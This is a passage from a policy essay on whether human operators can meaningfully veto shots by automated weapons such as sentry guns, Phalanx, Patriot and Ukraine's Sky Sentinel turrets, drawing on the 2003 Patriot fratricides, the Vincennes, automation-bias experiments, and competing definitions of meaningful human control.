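The number of states with supervised defences depends on what one counts. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing systems with a supervised mode. SIPRI found automatic air defence systems in the arsenals of at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type. Its map of these countries also includes "semi-automatic" systems, so 89 is not a count of states that let a machine fire without approval. SIPRI found only ten countries with vehicles fitted with active protection systems.

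Many governments regard these defences as outside the debate. *Keeping Control* (Kayser and Denk, 2017), a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, reports Britain's view that the talks should not cover the highly automated weapons already in service. France excluded supervised weapons because an operator remains involved, and Norway excluded existing automatic weapons because they work within tight limits of time and space.

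*Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, describes most older sensor-triggered weapons as defensive. They often stay in one place, have an operator beside them and strike only a limited type of target.

Most of that description also fits a sentry gun on a border, which is defensive, does not move, and may have somebody watching it. But a sentry gun shoots at people, who, unlike missiles, may be civilians or may surrender. An operator who knows that a shape is human therefore still has nearly everything to decide about the target, whereas little is left to decide about an object known to be a missile on course for the ship. The argument from speed is also weaker for a sentry gun, because a man on foot usually gives an operator time to look at him.

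Velez-Green disputes that last point. He argues that an operator who has to approve each shot could lose track of waves of attackers, and that even a split second's delay could let a sniper escape. He therefore thinks a supervised gun would defend the DMZ better and make a North Korean attack less likely. This is a serious military argument for a heavily fortified border. But he concedes that the operator would probably not foresee a wrongful shot in time to prevent it, and could only stop further ones. He would accept that risk where armies can keep civilians out, but thinks such a gun would do more harm than good on the US-Mexico border.

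Ship and air defences also shoot at objects that carry people. Scharre and Horowitz say that supervised systems target "objects (missiles, rockets or aircraft), not people", but an aircraft may have a crew and passengers. The ICRC adds high-speed boats to the list of targets. The distinction between objects and people is much weaker for a boat than for a missile, since the boat could belong to attackers or to a fisherman. Human judgement can fail here too, as it did in 1988 when an American crew used Aegis to shoot down an Iranian airliner.

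### New turrets against drones

In 2026 Ukraine put robotic machine-gun turrets on bridges in Kyiv to shoot down Russia's jet-powered drones. They look like sentry guns, but their targets are more like those of Phalanx. UNITED24 (2026), the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, calls them Sky Sentinel and says more than 12 are protecting Kyiv, with eight more to come in the surrounding region.

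Ukrainian officials have openly advertised the turrets' automation. Ayobami (2026), in *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones*, reports that an air force spokesman, Yuri Ignat, said they use optical vision and AI "to eliminate the human factor and deliver strikes". Ignat put their range at little more than a kilometre and said they were no panacea. Serowik (2026), in *Sky Sentinel*, a US Army paper, says the system autonomously detects, tracks and engages drones, and that each turret costs $150,000.

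These descriptions make firing without approval likely, but they do not prove it. "Eliminating the human factor" could mean that no person authorises the shot, or that a person authorises it and the computer aims, which is the hard part when the target is a small, fast drone. Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* describes the advantage as fewer human errors and less dependence on an operator's reactions, and either arrangement would offer some of that.

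The word "autonomous" is similarly ambiguous in American announcements, where a turret can be called autonomous because it finds and follows a drone, whether or not it also decides when to shoot. Roaten reports in *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon* that the Marines have chosen technology from Allen Control Systems, which makes the Bullfrog turret, for a light air defence vehicle. In *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles*, Roaten reports that the US Army awarded the company a $1.5 million contract to fit Bullfrog to combat vehicles for tests against drones.

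Few people will object to a machine that shoots down an attack drone over a city, but bullets that miss could hit bystanders. Aiming a similar turret at people on the ground would also require new software and perhaps little else.

### A veto that outsiders cannot inspect

With guns such as Super aEgis II, whether the operator has a veto depends on a setting that a photograph of the gun doesn't show. Nearly everything outsiders know about that setting comes from the manufacturer or the armed forces. Most mines are easier for outsiders to assess, because an expert who examines the fuse can work out what will set the mine off and whether a person has any part in it.

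An honest answer may also go out of date. The ICRC's background paper says a software change could be enough to let a remotely operated sentry gun attack by itself, if it can already select targets. Samsung's statement that the SGR-A1 could not fire automatically may have been true of the version it was selling in 2010, but it doesn't cover later versions. An army might also change the mode in an emergency. If Velez-Green is right that operators could not keep up with a mass attack, commanders would have most reason to abandon approval mode once fighting began, which a peacetime demonstration would not reveal.

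Scharre and Horowitz are somewhat reassured that the operators of supervised defences are close enough to switch them off by hand. The switch gives an operator a veto only if the operator is present, watching and free to use it. An inspector could check that the switch exists, but would have to see the gun in operation to know whether those conditions are met.

| System | Modes available | Mode reported in use | Targets | Human veto |
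|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 | Approval; supervised mode disputed | Approval; retired by 2017 | People | Yes, in approval mode |
| Super aEgis II | Approval, supervised and unsupervised | Approval, according to its maker | People | Yes in approval mode; in supervised mode if there is time; none in unsupervised mode |
| Sentry Tech | Approval; some reports suggest automatic fire | Approval, by remote control | People | Yes, in approval mode |
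| Phalanx | Approval and supervised | Probably supervised | Mainly missiles; similar guns also engage aircraft and fast boats | Yes, if there is time |
| Trophy and similar systems | Automatic fire, with an off switch | Automatic fire | Rockets and missiles | Hardly ever over a single shot |
| Sky Sentinel | Automatic engagement; any approval mode unclear | Unclear | Drones | Unclear |

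## Whether an operator can use a veto in time

A gun can have a stop button, and an operator sitting beside it, without the operator being able to prevent a wrong shot. To use a veto, a person needs several things, and lacking any one of them can make the button useless:

- *Time.* The weapon may fire before the operator has worked out what it is aiming at.
- *Information.* The operator may see only the machine's own label for the target and have nothing to check it against.
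- *Attention.* After hours in which nothing happens, the operator may have stopped watching, or stopped doubting.
- *Authority.* Orders or training may push the operator to let the machine fire.
- *A working link.* Jamming or a broken radio can cut the operator off from the weapon, or from people who know what else is in the area.

A minute is plenty of time for an operator to use a veto if they already suspect a mistake, but it is little help to an operator who has no reason to suspect one.

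### How many seconds there are

Suppose a ship's radar stands 20 metres above the sea and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away. This distance comes from a standard approximation, 4.12 × (√20 + √5), which allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the air. The table compares two such missiles with a person walking towards a guarded fence. All the speeds and the missiles' distances are assumptions.

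| What approaches | Speed | First detectable at | Time to arrive | Time over the last stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower missile | 300 m/s | 28 km | 92 seconds | 7 seconds for 2 km |
| Faster missile | 700 m/s | 28 km | 39 seconds | 3 seconds for 2 km |
| Person on foot | 1.4 m/s | 2.2 km | 26 minutes | Over 9 minutes for 800 m |

If the radar detects the missile at the horizon and the gun opens fire at 2 kilometres, the crew have about 85 seconds to examine the slower missile before the gun fires, or 37 seconds for the faster one. But the radar may not immediately detect a small object just above the waves. If it first detects the missile at 2 kilometres, the crew have seven seconds to examine and respond to the slower missile, or three for the faster one, which is enough time to press a button but hardly enough to find out whether they should.

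Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems from public sources. Several short-range guns and missiles, including the Goalkeeper and the Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds in automatic mode from detecting a target to engaging it. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate and abort in that time. Their figures come partly from manufacturers' marketing and describe how fast a system can react. A crew that detects a target early may have longer, so the figures are better evidence of the minimum time available than of the typical time.

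The person in the last row is far slower. The row combines the night detection range reported for the Super aEgis II with the firing range reported for the SGR-A1. An operator would have time to study the person through a camera, challenge them, call a supervisor and wait for an answer. But if someone broke from cover 100 metres away and ran at 5 metres a second, the operator would have only 20 seconds.

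Commanders can also choose to shorten the time for a veto. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites reports that the Maven Smart System, software that helps American forces identify targets, gave senior commanders information within minutes during the war against Iran. Such information used to take hours or days to reach them. If the target is a building, the software's speed does not prevent a commander from taking longer to approve the strike.

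### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two Patriot settings, which correspond to approval mode and supervised mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

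The first was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no reply and launched a missile in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

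The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably more reliable, because its members had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions his figure only in passing. If the crew did have a minute, they needed a reason to spend it looking for a mistake more than they needed extra time.

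The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked several things that could have given them a reason to veto the engagement. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Their system also lacked one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft used, and the Tornado's transponder had a fault that its own crew did not know about. The Patriot's classification criteria were very broad, because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Army had also trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

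The unanswered query must have looked to the crew like independent confirmation that the target was hostile. But the computer had already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria, so the crew were partly counting the same evidence twice. *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* (Bode and Huelss, 2021) cites the Tornado shootdown as a case in which people were in the loop but lacked the information to question the machine's output competently. More time alone would not have given them that information, although here it would probably have let the computer correct its own error.

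Commanders then tried to add a pause by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. Hawley recounts that the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a shot. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile there to detect, the missile's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18.

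The tactical director had held a veto and given it up without realising it. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight, because it judged that there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley reasonably calls this hindsight bias, since the director could hardly be expected to cancel within seconds a launch they had not meant to order, because of an aircraft that the system had not reported as the target.

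Patriot's mistakes were rare relative to the number of coalition flights, but not relative to the number of times it engaged a target. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, two of which (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. The second figure matters more to an operator, who has to judge only the flights that set off an alarm. When friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles, a large share of even a very accurate system's alarms can be false.

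The Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But the Board concluded that largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended more operator control.

Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley replies, in effect, that they mostly cannot, because people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and those who rarely control it themselves are slower to notice trouble and step in. The Army had made this worse after the 1991 Gulf War by reducing its crews' training and experience.

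### The Vincennes, where a person approved the shot

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The captain had approved the shot, so approval mode may not be enough to prevent such a disaster.

According to Bode and Watts, who draw on the Pentagon's investigation, the airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47 and the decision to fire came at 10:51. The crew spent those four minutes in a skirmish with Iranian gunboats. They took the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending towards them, although their display showed it climbing. Aegis, the ship's combat system, had automatically changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know this, and the officer who could have checked the altitude did not. The crew also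 treated the airliner's failure to answer their warnings as a sign of hostility, though its pilot was probably not monitoring those channels.

USS Sides, a frigate in the same waters, had the same radar data. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane. The information needed for a veto therefore existed, though it was probably easier to read calmly on a ship that did not seem to be the target.

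Kahn and colleagues describe the disaster as a case of too little trust in a machine. They say Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that identification. The Pentagon's findings, as Bode and Watts quote them, contradict this. Aegis could not determine an aircraft's type and left that to human judgement. The correct information that the crew disregarded was about altitude.

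The captain also had a strong reason to fear holding fire. In May 1987, the captain of another American ship in the Gulf, USS Stark, had watched an Iraqi jet and decided not to engage it. The jet's missiles killed 37 sailors, and the Navy then gave its commanders there more freedom to shoot. A captain who remembers the Stark can still refuse a shot, but knows that superiors worry more about a failure to fire than about a mistaken shot.

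In January 2020, an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran with a Tor-M1 missile system, killing 176 people. Bode and Watts report the Revolutionary Guards' account, in which the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had about ten seconds to decide whether to fire. The Guards say the operator tried to ask for authorisation, but jamming or heavy communications traffic stopped the request from getting through. The Guards shot down the airliner themselves, so they had an interest in blaming one operator and a bad connection. If their account is true, the operator took the lack of a reply as permission to fire, and no superior had a chance to veto the shot.

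Bode and Watts conclude from such cases that automation has turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors, whose jobs are both minimal and impossibly complex. Operators have too little to do in quiet periods to stay alert, and may have too much to take in during a crisis. The cases cannot show how often this leads to a wrong shot, because Bode and Watts chose ones in which something had gone wrong, and an operator who stops a bad shot is unlikely to make the news. But the failures occurred in several armed forces, and in approval mode as well as in more automatic settings.

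### What experiments show about automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how far people rely on a machine's advice in a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as the shape of its tail.

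After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and were allowed to change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still being tested.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Their background in AI, meaning their knowledge, familiarity and experience, affected how often they switched after advice from an AI. The predicted switching rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

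The pattern fits that explanation, but switching was the right choice for anyone who had misidentified the aircraft and then received correct advice. Participants also made up their minds before they received the machine's advice, whereas the operator of a supervised gun first sees the target the machine has picked. Seeing the machine's choice first may make it harder to form an independent view, so the experiment could understate the problem. It also left out the long hours of waiting and the danger of being hit.

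Kahn and colleagues ran the same test in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets switched less often than 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. The paper's tables give rates of 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, while its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. On either set of figures, the cadets' rate was about 40 per cent lower.

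The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when it had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. Testing made virtually no difference among the public. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI mattered little to the cadets.

This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's military and AI training may be the reason, though they say they cannot prove it. At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation, which is that people who are good at a task have less reason to take advice on it. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, barely better than chance. The public also took the survey three years before the cadets did, before many people had used AI chatbots.

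Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 paper in which Lyell and Coiera report that people consistently make more errors of this kind when an aid is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that holds for weapons, improving a gun's target recognition will reduce the wrong shots it attempts but may make its operator less likely to stop the ones that remain.

### Whether training, design and slower settings can help

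Defenders of supervised weapons can reply that these failures have remedies. Hawley reports that after 2003 the Army added more oversight of Patriot engagement decisions, included incidents like the two shootdowns in its training, and taught operators how to question the system's classifications.

Hawley observed a later test of upgraded software and a larger command team, and found that engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. He also thought the unit had been badly prepared, so the test is weak evidence of what a well-trained crew could do. Ten years later he wrote that such incidents still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script, and that training had not become substantially longer. The Army has therefore not really tried his recommended remedy of long practice on difficult and confusing cases.

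Hawley is pessimistic about asking people to supervise a highly automated weapon reliably, though he gives some reason to think it could work. In air traffic control centres, in nuclear submarines and on the flight decks of aircraft carriers, people manage complex and dangerous operations with few failures. But he says this takes a culture of constant wariness, which is hard to keep up and often puts a unit at odds with the rest of its organisation.

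Better design can give operators information they lack. After the Vincennes disaster, the Navy spent seven years on research and changed the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error. Bode and Watts cite the French Crotale system, whose maker says that an infrared camera lets operators see whether a radar blip is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. The camera image helps because it does not depend on the radar's classification. Similarly, Kahn and colleagues report research on automation bias which found that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the machine's output independently. Some explanations of that output can increase misplaced trust. But verification takes time, so it helps an operator at a border more than one on a ship under attack.

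A slower setting creates that time but can put the defenders at risk. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. A stricter veto can prevent wrong shots, but it can also leave a defence unable to do its job. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved each engagement. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Patriot units launched no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at them.

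The British inquiry's advice on the classification criteria partly avoids that trade-off. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. With a narrower target profile, the computer might never have classified the Tornado as a missile, and the crew would have had nothing to veto. But a profile that is too narrow could miss a real attack.

### What makes a veto real

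An operator who can stop the weapon by pressing a button has a nominal veto. The veto is real only if the operator will probably notice when the machine picks the wrong target and stop the weapon before it fires. Bode and Watts set out three conditions for this in addition to the ability to abort. Operators must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it.

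Armed forces could test whether crews can veto a wrong shot in time by putting friendly and civilian aircraft into exercises without warning the crews, and counting how many wrong shots they stop. They would also have to count how many correct shots the crews stop, since a crew that vetoed everything would leave its ship undefended. They would learn much less from counting vetoes in actual service, where operators may rarely refuse a shot because the machine is rarely wrong, or because they no longer check.

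An operator who has nine minutes to watch a man approach a fence can have a real veto, provided that the camera shows more than a warm shape and orders allow the operator to refuse. A ship's crew whose radar first detects a missile 2 kilometres away can almost never veto the first burst, even if the gun is officially in supervised mode. Those few seconds also give the crew little chance to fulfil a legal duty to cancel a mistaken attack. The last good opportunity to prevent a wrong shot came earlier, when somebody decided to let the gun fire by itself in those waters at targets matching that profile.

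## What meaningful human control has been taken to mean

The last good opportunity to prevent a wrong shot may come before anyone switches a gun on, and the main definitions of "meaningful human control" disagree about whether a decision made that early is enough. Some require a person who can stop each strike, while others accept a weapon that nobody can stop, provided that somebody made a well-informed decision to activate it.

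### Where the phrase comes from

The British organisation Article 36, which campaigns for limits on weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The British government had just assured parliament that its weapons would "always be under human control". But in 2011 its Ministry of Defence had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. Article 36 objected in *Killer Robots* (2013) that somebody always sets some limits on what a weapon does, so a promise of "human control" means very little until the government explains how much control it will require.

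Article 36 called instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three minimum requirements:

- *Information.* The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's likely effects there, and the reason why a particular object has come up as a target.
- *Action.* An operator must do something to start the attack.
- *Accountability.* The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the results.

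An individual attack can include several targets. If a commander sends a weapon against five tanks that scouts have just seen in a small wood, one decision can reasonably cover all five. If the weapon then flies on to look for tanks in the next valley, Article 36 would want a person to make a new decision, because the new targets and their surroundings need separate consideration. Others soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". In 2014 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that the shorter phrase could refer to control over a weapon, over its targeting functions or over each attack.

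Article 36 developed the idea in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control*, a background paper for the UN talks of April 2016. It started from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses a "fire" button at a computer's signal, without understanding what is going on, is not exercising control in any real sense. To describe what more a person needs, the group proposed four elements:

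- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users
- accurate information about the outcome the users want, the technology and the place where it will operate
- timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention
- accountability, which covers the commander and also the people who produce and maintain the weapon

The third element comes nearest to a human veto, but Article 36 says only that some capacity to intervene "may be necessary" if a weapon operates for a long time, because the commander's information goes out of date. For a similar reason, a larger area means less control if the surroundings are equally complex, though a commander may understand a wide stretch of open sea better than a few streets. Article 36's example of intervention is stopping the weapon's independent operation, which is a weaker power than stopping one particular strike.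 An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an American research centre, likewise observes that the earliest version of the idea did not entail physical control over the weapon.

Article 36 worried most that autonomous weapons would let commanders broaden what counts as an attack. If a commander could treat a month of strikes across a province as one attack, a single decision at the start would satisfy a rule about "individual attacks". The group therefore wanted people to make legal judgements about specific events, in a small area and over a short time, though it gave no figures for either. It asked how widely a group of enemy vehicles could spread out before a commander no longer knew enough to judge an attack on them, and conceded that the answer could not be found in existing law or in its own four elements.

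### Control through decisions made before activation

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, argue that a definition is impractical if it rules out weapons that people already use without controversy. They say a usable definition has to fit a fighter pilot who relies entirely on sensors and computers to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, and a soldier who enters a room and may have a fraction of a second to decide whether the person inside is a civilian. Their example of someone without control is a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, the person has fired it, but without knowing anything about the target or the consequences.

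From these cases they derive three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, in a way that ensures effective control over its use.

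None of the three requires a human veto. Horowitz and Scharre say that requirements to abort or redirect a weapon after launch "lack feasibility and precedent in warfare". In supervised defences of ships and bases, they find human control in the rules of engagement, in the decision to switch the system on, and in the presence of someone who can switch it off. They count this control as meaningful even though nobody approves each shot.

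They do not specify the level at which people must exercise control. A senior commander who sets the rules of engagement, an officer who orders a particular attack and an engineer who programs the weapon all make decisions that matter, and a weapon might satisfy the definition at one level but not at another. They also take no side on what the phrase adds to the law. Some writers treat it as a way to ensure that people can obey the existing rules. Others, whom Horowitz and Scharre call maximalists, treat it as a separate requirement, so an army could follow every other rule and still use a weapon illegally.

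Basing the definition on existing weapons keeps it realistic but makes it a poor tool for criticising those weapons. Horowitz and Scharre partly guard against this by appealing only to weapons whose use is uncontroversial, and they do not discuss mines. The precedent they cite for weapons that cannot be recalled also proves less than they suggest, because a person has usually chosen the target of such a weapon.

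The Dutch government relied even more heavily on early decisions. Under its "wider loop" approach, commanders exercise control while they plan a strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, see some use for this when planners already know a target and its location, as with a bunker. They object to it for weapons that search for targets, because a loitering munition may still be circling after civilians have moved into the area, and a commander who had control only during planning can no longer intervene.

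### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy also allows people to exercise control early. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where to send a weapon and when to activate it, even without the power to stop a strike.

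The similarity to Horowitz and Scharre's definition reflects both men's ties to the directive. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original in 2012, according to the introduction to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) describes Horowitz, by then the head of a Pentagon policy office, explaining the 2023 version to reporters. The two standards are therefore not independent evidence that this is the right way to define control.

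The Department of Defense relies on a review to give "appropriate" some content. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the armed forces field them. Among other things, they check that:

- the design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement
- the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask an operator for further input
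- the design and the planned use take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets
- testers have planned or carried out realistic trials, including trials against an enemy who tries to defeat the weapon
- lawyers have reviewed it

The limit on time and area is the most concrete of these, and it restricts the weapon before activation. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit its use of these waivers and make the reviews transparent.

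The review also applies to a weapon with both an autonomous mode and one in which a person picks the targets. An American sentry gun with a hidden automatic setting would therefore have to pass the review even if its crews only ever used the mode that requires human approval. This deals with part of the problem outsiders face with guns such as Super aEgis II, but only inside one government and only if the officials know about the setting.

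A weapon needs no senior review if an operator supervises it, it attacks only "materiel" (equipment, not people), and it is used to defend a ship, vehicle or base against attacks that arrive too quickly or in too large a number. The Department of Defense defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon can meet that definition even if its first shot is a mistake, provided the operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.

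A victim-activated mine fits the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, but the directive excludes mines, along with unguided munitions and cyber weapons. The Pentagon has not applied its test of appropriate human judgement to mines, so their exclusion does not mean that they pass it.

The 2023 revision made the directive nine pages longer, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch noted that it kept the old definition of them almost word for word. The directive was probably still in force in mid-2026. That July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

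### Accounts that put a person at the engagement

The strictest well-known standard comes from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics with no connection to the ICRC. Horowitz and Scharre quote its 2014 statement to criticise it. ICRAC wanted whoever commands or operates the weapon to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack, and to be able to respond if anything there had changed since the planning stage. People also had to take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm. ICRAC also required a means of suspending or aborting the attack quickly.

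Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have used weapons without a perfect view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult. This is a good objection to the word "full", but a weaker one to the demand for a way to abort, which ICRAC could limit to weapons that pick their own targets.

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and one of ICRAC's founders, replaced the single standard with five levels of supervision, running from the most human control to the least:

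1. A person deliberates about a target and then starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program picks the target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program picks the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program picks the target and attacks without human involvement.

The last three correspond to the approval, supervised and unsupervised modes. Sharkey considered the time-limited veto too weak because a short deadline encourages automation bias and leaves the operator little time for doubt.

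Amoroso and Tamburrini, writing for ICRAC in 2019, kept the scale but changed its lower end slightly. At their fourth level, the operator can override the machine's choices and abort the attack, and they mention no time limit. They argue that human control should act as a fail-safe when a weapon malfunctions, allow courts to hold somebody responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives, and they choose between levels on that basis. They suspect that any single level would be too strict for some weapons and too lax for others.

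Their default is therefore one of the top two levels, with exceptions that states would negotiate and write down as "if-then" rules. Each rule would depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works:

| If | Then the minimum is |
|---|---|
| Planners chose the target in advance | Level 3: an operator confirms that nothing relevant has changed, then approves |
| The weapon targets people, or objects with people inside, where there are no civilians, as in a desert or on the high seas | Level 3: an operator checks for anyone who is wounded or surrendering, then approves |
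| The weapon only defends people against incoming shells, rockets or missiles | Level 4: an operator supervises and can abort |
| The weapon loiters, learns how to make decisions, or works in a swarm | A strong reason to require level 1 or 2 |

They rule out level 5, unless the limits on time and space are so tight that a person has in effect made the targeting decision. They count a salvo of missiles that divide a specific line of tanks among themselves as level 1, because a person chose that line of tanks. They are more doubtful about Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside a box drawn by its operator. An early version could work only this way. That version was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser. Like the buyers of Super aEgis II, the Royal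 Air Force wanted more human control than any treaty on autonomous weapons required.

A joint study for SIPRI and the ICRC relies less on levels. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, combine three types of control:

- *On the weapon.* Designers and users restrict its target profile, its range, its effects and the time it stays active, and can add a mechanism that shuts it down if it goes outside those limits.
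- *On the environment.* Armed forces keep civilians away with fences, warnings or exclusion zones at sea and in the air.
- *On the interaction between human and machine.* Operators supervise the weapon and can intervene.

Together these must give the user reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and let them exercise judgement in the specific attack. Most situations call for all three, but commanders can make up for weakness in one by strengthening another. If more missiles approach a ship than its crew can follow, a narrower target profile and a better-enforced exclusion zone can compensate for poor supervision. But careful design and planning are not a substitute for control at the point of use.

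Participants at a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019 tested the approach on fictional weapons on land, at sea and in the air. No single combination of controls suited every case. But Boulanin and colleagues conclude that weapons aimed at people are likely to need at least a human supervisor in all circumstances. A soldier can surrender at any moment, and neither a fence nor a timer can respond to that. Weapons aimed at objects might not need a supervisor in some narrow circumstances, if the other two types of control keep protected people safe.

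### Control as a response to human reasons

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account with two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. The account does not depend on when a person steps in.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander wants to stop armed attackers but has good reason to spare anyone who surrenders. A system that tracks these reasons holds its fire when an attacker drops his rifle and raises his hands. The "system" includes people as well as hardware, so a gun and an attentive operator can together respond to a surrender that the gun alone would fail to detect.

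*Tracing* means that at least one person who designed or uses the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it. Others can then fairly hold that person answerable. If the engineers understand the software but don't know where the army will use it, and the soldiers know the place but not the software, there may be nobody who meets this condition.

Neither condition requires a veto, so a person could control a weapon that they are unable to stop, if it already behaves as the relevant reasons require. An operator with a stop button may also lack control because they don't understand the machine well enough to know when to press it, which is roughly what happened to the Patriot crews in 2003. The account explains such failures better than one based on buttons and modes, but it would be much harder to write into a treaty. An inspector can check whether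 a gun has an approval mode but can hardly check whether it responds to every relevant reason, and states would disagree about which reasons are relevant.

### Three weapons under every account

The differences are easier to see when every account has to deal with the same weapons:

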